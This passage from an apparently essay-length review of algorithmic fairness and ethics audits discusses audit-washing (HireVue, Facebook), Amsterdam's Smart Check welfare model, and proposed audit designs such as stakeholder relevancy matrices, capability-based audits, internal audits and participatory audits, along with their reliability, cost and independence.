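Balayn and colleagues' before-and-after comparison involved ten people, and a proper comparison would need many more. If 20% of developers who only measure fairness went on to question a system's purpose, and 40% did so when they also held a structured discussion, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

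Interviews are more useful for learning why people stop reflecting. They point to deadlines, employers who reward only cost savings, and a lack of colleagues from other fields. Any of these could limit reflection whether or not a team measures fairness. Most fieldwork with developers and auditors dates from 2021 and 2022, so it may not describe current practice well.

### HireVue and audit-washing

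A company decides how to describe an audit publicly, even if the audit makes its own staff think. In early 2021 HireVue, a video-interview company, announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) and, according to Tech Monitor, presented the audit as clearing its tools of bias. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the company's summary misleading because the auditors had been told to examine only one very narrow use of the technology.

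Critics had a more basic objection to HireVue's software, which had analysed candidates' facial features and movements: it reminded them of physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from a person's face. If facial movements do not show who would be good at a job, the tool would not be worth using even if it gave every group equal scores. Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, told Tech Monitor that audits can legitimise technologies based on harmful ideas and distract people from examining those technologies' assumptions.

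The dispute over how HireVue publicised the audit shows that a narrow result can serve as broad reassurance even when a company hires an outside auditor. Because the dispute was about publicity, it does not show that ORCAA did poor work or that HireVue's designers learned nothing.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for cases in which an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company complies with norms or laws. The company can then "claim credit without doing the work". Its examples include a privacy assessment that Google submitted to US regulators, which suggested perfect compliance although courts had ruled against several Google services during the same period. Such assessments check a company against its own goals, much as a fairness audit does when an employer picks its own fairness measure.

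A company can also commission an audit and then do little about its criticisms. Facebook ordered a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. In their final report in July 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals, and the report contained no concrete commitments. Although this audit mostly concerned the company's policies rather than its algorithms, it suggests that even careful ethical judgement by auditors may have little effect if the people in charge are free to ignore it.

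### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government tested Smart Check, a model meant to detect possible welfare fraud, for bias and adjusted it before relying on it. Meanwhile, a council of benefit recipients objected to the project itself. The city had dropped the model after a pilot by the time Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025.

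Investigators can request a flagged person's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their home, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Gelman's blog post about the findings. The passage describes this as potentially stressful or even traumatising. Equalising error rates would spread wrongful investigations more evenly between groups, but innocent people would still go through them.

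Gelman understood from the report that the model also did not achieve its stated goals very well, so the city could not easily have defended it as a fair way to catch more fraud.

In this case, measuring bias did not prevent a debate about the system's purpose, since both happened during the same project. But the objection came from benefit recipients, and no adjustment to the model's error rates could have answered it. One reader of Gelman's post questioned the welfare system as well as the model, and suggested a universal basic income because there would be very little fraud to detect if everyone received the payment.

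## Audits designed to bring out ethical judgment

In Amsterdam, the people who questioned the fraud model's purpose did so outside the city's bias tests. Several researchers have designed audits that require someone to raise such questions. Most still include fairness measures, but people must also decide whose interests are at stake and what the tool assumes about them.

### Matching measurements to interests

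Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, describe an audit that looks for ways an algorithm could harm its stakeholders, meaning anyone its use could affect. The auditor first establishes the audit's purpose and how people use the tool, since much of the harm may come from that use. For example, how a loan officer uses a risk score may matter more than any statistical bias in it.

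The auditor then lists the stakeholders and their interests. For the hiring tool, the stakeholders include applicants, recruiters, the employer, the vendor and society. Some groups of applicants need their own entries because the tool could harm them in particular ways. For instance, a recorded interview poses a greater risk to an applicant with a stammer.

Next, the auditor scores the tool on 13 metrics: two for bias, three for effectiveness, four for transparency, two for direct harms such as the potential for abuse, and two for security. A score can be a written assessment, a category such as "good" or "bad", or a number.

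Finally, the auditor fills in a "relevancy matrix", judging how much a poor score on each metric would threaten each interest. In Brown and colleagues' example of essay-grading software, bias has low relevance to students' privacy, while transparency about what happens to their data has high relevance.

The matrix below is for the hiring tool after its makers retrained it to reach an impact ratio of 0.82. The last three columns show how relevant each metric is to three interests of applicants.

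| Metric | Finding | Score | Avoiding discrimination | Privacy | Contesting a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal bias | Impact ratio of 0.82 | Good | High | Low | Low |
| Accuracy | Judges 80% of applicants correctly | Fair | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Explainability | Recruiters cannot explain a low score | Poor | Medium | Low | **High** |
| Transparency of data use | Applicants do not know how long the vendor keeps recordings | Poor | Medium | **High** | Medium |

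The auditor looks for poor scores with high relevance, which appear here in bold. The tool passes the bias assessment but has two other problems. Applicants don't know what happens to their recordings, and nobody can tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. A regulator responsible only for discrimination would look only at the bias column and find nothing to flag.

When auditors score the tool separately from judging relevance, different people can do the two jobs, and auditors can reuse the relevance ratings for similar tools. In *The Algorithm Audit*, a blog post about the paper, Brown (2021) adds that this separation forces the auditor to think about each stakeholder explicitly.

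Only a small part of Brown and colleagues' paper is about measuring a tool's impact on protected groups, although Ratti and Graves cite it as an example of this. To score societal bias, the auditor checks whether the tool systematically favours some groups. The other bias metric, statistical bias, can cover errors that affect everyone equally, and the remaining 11 metrics are about other things. Brown and colleagues also criticise audits that focus on narrow, technical ideas of fairness.

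The criticism still applies to the societal bias row. Brown and colleagues do not explain which fairness measure the auditor should use there, so the hiring team could still pick the impact ratio because it has no data for any other measure. They present the design as a sketch and say the scoring rubrics need much more work. They also admit that some of the most serious problems, such as a tool whose use itself violates people's rights, do not fit neatly into the matrix.

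### Choosing the measure after discussing the harms

The three authors have also assessed clients' systems through BABL AI, the firm that audited pymetrics. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (Hasan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), they and two co-authors draw lessons from four years of this work. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from describing real cases, so readers cannot check the lessons against what happened.

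Their assessments begin by searching broadly for possible harms. The assessors read academic research and news reports about similar technology, then talk to developers, support staff and users. They rule nothing out at this stage, so that they do not dismiss an unfamiliar harm.

To rank the harms, they then multiply the likelihood of each by its severity, both for the tool and for the closest alternative without AI. For example, poor transcription might make the hiring tool wrongly reject 6% of qualified applicants who stammer, while recruiters on the phone would wrongly reject 2%. Nerves might lead to the rejection of 10% of qualified applicants under either method. Nerves would do more harm overall, but the transcription problem should rank higher in an assessment of the tool, because the tool increases wrongful rejections of applicants who stammer and doesn't change the number caused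 by nerves.

The assessors decide how to test for bias only after this. If they are most worried about qualified people losing opportunities, they compare false-negative rates. For jobs in medicine or engineering, false positives may also be a serious concern, because an unqualified recruit could hurt someone. This answers Ratti and Graves better than the matrix does, since a discussion of harms guides the choice of measure. The assessors also agree the scope with the client and commit to the test data before they see any results, which makes it harder to choose a measure just because the tool passes it.

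Hasan and colleagues call this work an assessment rather than an audit because the assessors advise the client and are not independent of it. This closer relationship helps the assessors tailor their recommendations. But Hasan and colleagues warn that the advice "may come to nothing" unless the client is seriously committed.

The firm's audits under New York's law are more formal. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a company meets a published list of requirements. The law requires only an analysis of disparate impact, but their criteria also require the company to have assessed the tool's risks and to have put someone in charge of them who can influence changes to the product. The company must also justify which outcome it counted as favourable, for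 example interviews rather than job offers.

In this version, the auditor mostly checks evidence that the company supplies. BABL AI has used the framework since 2022, so its 2023 "PASS" for pymetrics was presumably based on it. If so, requiring a risk assessment did not lead anyone to publish results for each job. Bommasani and colleagues later found the disparities at that level.

### Asking what people need in order to benefit

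Ratti and Graves base their own audit on the capability approach, a way of comparing people's quality of life that began with the economist Amartya Sen. They mostly follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version.

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in a strike. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving have similar functionings in that both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

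Conversion factors are the conditions a person needs to turn a resource into a capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark based on the same approach, lists health and literacy as personal factors, law and custom as social ones, and distance and infrastructure as environmental ones. The standard example is a bicycle, which greatly expands what someone can do in the Netherlands but is little use in a desert.

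The central question for an auditor is which conversion factors the developers assume people have, meaning the conditions that let someone make use of a resource. To do well in a recorded interview, an applicant may need a quiet room, a fast connection and a free hour. Applicants who lack these may have less of an opportunity, even if the employer sends everyone the same invitation.

In Ratti and Graves's interpretation, the developers of the health algorithm that predicted costs in effect assumed that all patients had similar access to care. The developers used spending as a sign of illness for everyone, but it is a reasonable sign only among people who can get care.

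Ratti and Graves say access to care depends on things like a full-time job, health insurance, a stable income and living nearby. Yet lack of insurance cannot explain the gap Obermeyer and colleagues found, because all the patients in their study were insured. So besides listing plausible conditions, an auditor needs evidence about which ones people lack.

### The four steps of a capability audit

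Ratti and Graves illustrate the procedure with an imagined company that delivers nutritious meals to people with diabetes. An AI tool searches health records for the patients who would benefit most.

First, the developers document how they built the tool, from defining the problem to validating the model. They include standard documents such as model cards.

Second, software searches this documentation for passages relevant to conversion factors, using terms that the internal auditor and other experts have chosen. It might flag a decision to use only records that export cleanly from hospital systems. Scanned documents take much more work to process, but they may come from underserved areas, so leaving them out could exclude patients whose circumstances differ from those of other patients.

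Third, internal auditors who are ethicists or social scientists compare these passages with research on what patients need. For example, a patient may need a freezer and a microwave to use the meals, and someone without secure housing may lack these. The auditors also consider why information is missing. A patient with no recent test results may have had no transport to the clinic, or may be carefully monitoring their blood sugar at home.

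Fourth, the auditors and developers discuss the findings, perhaps in a workshop, and look for ways to improve the design. For example, if the company judges its success by glucose tests that patients do themselves, someone might point out that this assumes patients know more about their own health than most people do.

In the third step, auditors can still use fairness measures to see which groups the tool leaves out. The approach can also lead them to count capabilities instead of selections, using the same formula. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 patients with secure housing and 50 of 100 without it, an impact ratio of 1.0. If 45 of the selected patients with secure housing can store and heat the meals, but only 10 of the selected patients without it can, the shares who can benefit are 45% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.22.

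The second step seems the weakest. Software can find only what developers wrote down, and they may never have noticed their most harmful assumptions. If nobody on the team thought about freezers, no passage will mention them. The auditors can catch such gaps only by starting from their own list of what patients need and looking for what is missing. The audit also begins after preliminary development, when the project may already be hard to abandon.

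### Disputes about the list of capabilities

Ratti and Graves define AI ethics as the study of how AI tools affect ten central capabilities that Nussbaum considers essential to human dignity, including bodily health and control over one's environment. She holds that governments should secure a minimum level of each for everyone.

Both the list and the minimum are open to dispute. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list because he prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. Ratti and Graves acknowledge that Nussbaum's threshold is unclear. They also find that her definition of health describes a functioning rather than a capability, so they draw on the work of health researcher Jennifer Prah Ruger to define health capability as the opportunity to exercise personal responsibility in health matters. That definition is also disputable, since a very sick patient may care more about getting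 better than about taking responsibility.

Ratti and Graves themselves raise a related objection, that replacing vague principles with vague capabilities might only add a heavier theory. They reply that an auditor can break a capability down into conversion factors, which are much more concrete. For example, an auditor can see that a frozen meal is useless to someone who has nowhere to keep it without needing a theory of human dignity.

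This reply works well for finding problems, but less well for deciding what to do about them. To serve patients without secure housing, the company might need to collect data about where they live, which would reduce their privacy. Nussbaum does not allow trade-offs between central capabilities, and without a clear threshold the auditors cannot tell whether the loss of privacy, or the worse service without the data, is acceptable. Ratti and Graves avoid the problem in their example by considering only health.

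### Auditing a project from the inside

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose an earlier and more detailed internal audit. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The paper describes the five-stage process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", in deliberate contrast to the usual pace of AI development.

| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
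|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors review the system's purpose and whom it could affect | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors interview staff and begin listing possible failures | Map of those involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Auditors gather records of the data and model | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
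| Reflection | Auditors and engineers compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for reducing risks, development history, final report |

Raji and colleagues apply the stages to a fictional consultancy with two clients. One client wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. The auditors find that it could exclude autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for photographs is less common. The consultancy could go ahead after collecting more diverse data, making the automatic trigger optional and telling customers how images of their faces are stored.

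The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could help separate a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death. The auditors might conclude that the consultancy should delay or cancel this project.

The auditors use fairness measures mainly in the testing stage, but they also examine the values behind them. Raji and colleagues argue that an organisation must state its values to decide whether to worry more about false positives or false negatives. They warn against treating the measures as ends in themselves.

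Wu would go further and place an observer in the development team. The observer, a social scientist or ethicist, would keep an ethnographic audit trail, recording in real time how the team makes decisions and which options it rejects. Wu tried this kind of observation from October to December 2023 at a foundation building an AI system to report on international conferences.

One chatbot there answered questions by retrieving short passages from speeches. A passage in which Donald Trump called for a border wall could be official US policy or his personal opinion, depending on when he said it, and the passage alone might not show which. The team's manager treated this as a performance problem. Wu thinks it was also an ethical one, because the chatbot could mislead people about a government's position. The team had added a button that let users check answers against the source passages.

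An observer could have pointed this out while the team was still choosing a solution. But Wu has not tested the full method. He was also a paid intern at the foundation, where his ability to code helped him gain access, and a company with trade secrets may be less willing to let an observer in. Wu accepts that the method takes more resources than measuring fairness, and he recommends it mainly for new, fast-moving or high-stakes uses of AI.

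### Including the people affected

An in-house ethicist may miss what a rejected applicant would notice immediately. Raji and colleagues want members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, and other researchers have given such people a central role in the audit.

In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people at a conference workshop spent 30 minutes in groups looking for harms to queer communities in four case studies based on existing kinds of AI system. The researchers call the workshop a proof of concept. They did not compare it with a technical audit of the same systems, so they cannot show that participants found anything such an audit would have missed.

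*ECHO* (2025) gathers judgments from more people and puts them in a matrix. Each participant reads two short scenarios about a biased AI system and picks up to two harms it might cause a particular stakeholder. The matrix has a row for each stakeholder and a column for each type of bias, and each cell lists the harms participants chose most often. The matrix makes the results easy to compare, but it could leave out a serious harm that only a few participants recognised, perhaps because they had experienced it.

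People running such audits often recruit participants through crowdworking websites, which may not produce the best results, according to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026). Its researchers instead designed auditing tools with educators in Hawaiʻi.

Participants may also have little say over how their findings are used. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) observes that even audits by end users often aim to give developers technical recommendations. If so, when a participant thinks a system should not exist, the developers may record that objection as a list of things to fix.

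The largest of these efforts is a British project called Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies. It has a four-year budget of £3.4 million, 25 researchers and 23 partner organisations, according to RAi's *In Conversation with* (2024). The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes a free tool for organisations, policymakers and the public that the project announced in February 2026.

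### Verdicts, agreement and cost

The proposals produce different kinds of result, and researchers have tested few of them on real systems.

| Proposal | What comes out | Who decides what to do | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' matrix | Scores and flagged problems for each interest | Whoever uses the audit | Invented example; the team has used a related method with clients |
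| Capability audit | Suggested design changes | Developers and auditors in discussion | Invented example |
| Raji and colleagues' internal audit | Report and plan for reducing risks | Company leadership | Two invented clients |
| Ethnographic audit trail | Record of decisions and their context | Left open | Observation in one lab, but not the full method |
| Participatory audits | Harms that participants identify | Usually the developers | Workshops and early tools |

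Only the criterion audit gives a clear pass or fail, because it is limited to requirements an auditor can check. Turning the matrix into a rating requires someone to decide how many flags are too many.

A verdict is of little use if another auditor would reach a different one. None of the main proposals included a test of inter-rater reliability, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. Studies of related work suggest that low reliability could be a problem.

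In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. They disagreed most where the evidence was a written description rather than something they could inspect. Ethics audits rely heavily on written descriptions, so they may have the same problem. Even a one-level difference can change an audit's findings. In the hiring matrix, an auditor who rated explainability as highly rather than moderately relevant to discrimination would flag a third problem.

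More expertise may not make raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated mental-health AI and agreed poorly on every factor, and least on the items with the highest stakes. Their disagreements were systematic and reflected different clinical approaches, so better instructions might not have removed them.

How much agreement between auditors matters depends on the purpose of the audit. Brown and colleagues want a "consistent and repeatable assessment", so low agreement would be a serious failure. In Ratti and Graves's workshop, two auditors who disagreed about a patient's needs would give the developers something to discuss, but a regulator could hardly fine a company based on that discussion.

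It is easier to predict what kinds of work these audits will require than how much. With ten interests, Brown and colleagues' 13 metrics would require 130 relevance ratings, and each would need a written justification in a detailed audit. Keeping an ethnographic audit trail could occupy a skilled researcher for the whole project. The AstraZeneca audit took about 2,000 hours and did not include testing any models. For comparison, Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that certifying one system under the EU's AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or 10–14% of its development cost.

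The best hint that structured questions change people's thinking comes from a classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023). In it, 38 students took on roles such as product manager, and each team completed one of three existing impact assessments for an imagined AI system. Questionnaires before and after gave preliminary evidence that the exercise changed how students saw the system's risks and how much responsibility they thought AI experts had for addressing them. However, the students had chosen to take a course on AI and society, and they faced no deadlines or revenue targets.

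### Who can stop a project

None of these proposals gives the auditor a veto. The one by Raji and colleagues comes closest, because its audit takes place before launch and can inform a decision to abandon the product. But the company's leaders make that decision, and they also employ the auditors.

The most serious objection to internal audits is that the auditors share an interest with the company. An auditor who recommends cancelling a profitable product may damage their own career, and colleagues may pressure them to find a problem the team can fix. Raji and colleagues accept that this conflict exists and that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation.

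Raji and colleagues' main reply is that outsiders usually see only a tool's outputs, often after it has already harmed people. Internal auditors can examine the training data, question the engineers and intervene before launch. Industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals have long used internal audits to control risk, although they also face outside regulators. The researchers therefore see internal audits as one check among several, and their audit produces documents that an outside auditor could later examine.

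Hiring an outsider does not guarantee independence either. Lam and colleagues, who all worked for a firm that sells such audits, describe "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve their tool. An auditing firm that sets itself stricter rules than the law requires may lose business to one that does not.

Some safeguards would help in both cases. A company could let auditors report to its board instead of the product team, and commit in advance to publishing the auditors' findings and its own reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Managers could still launch the child-abuse screening tool against the auditors' advice, but they would have to explain why publicly.
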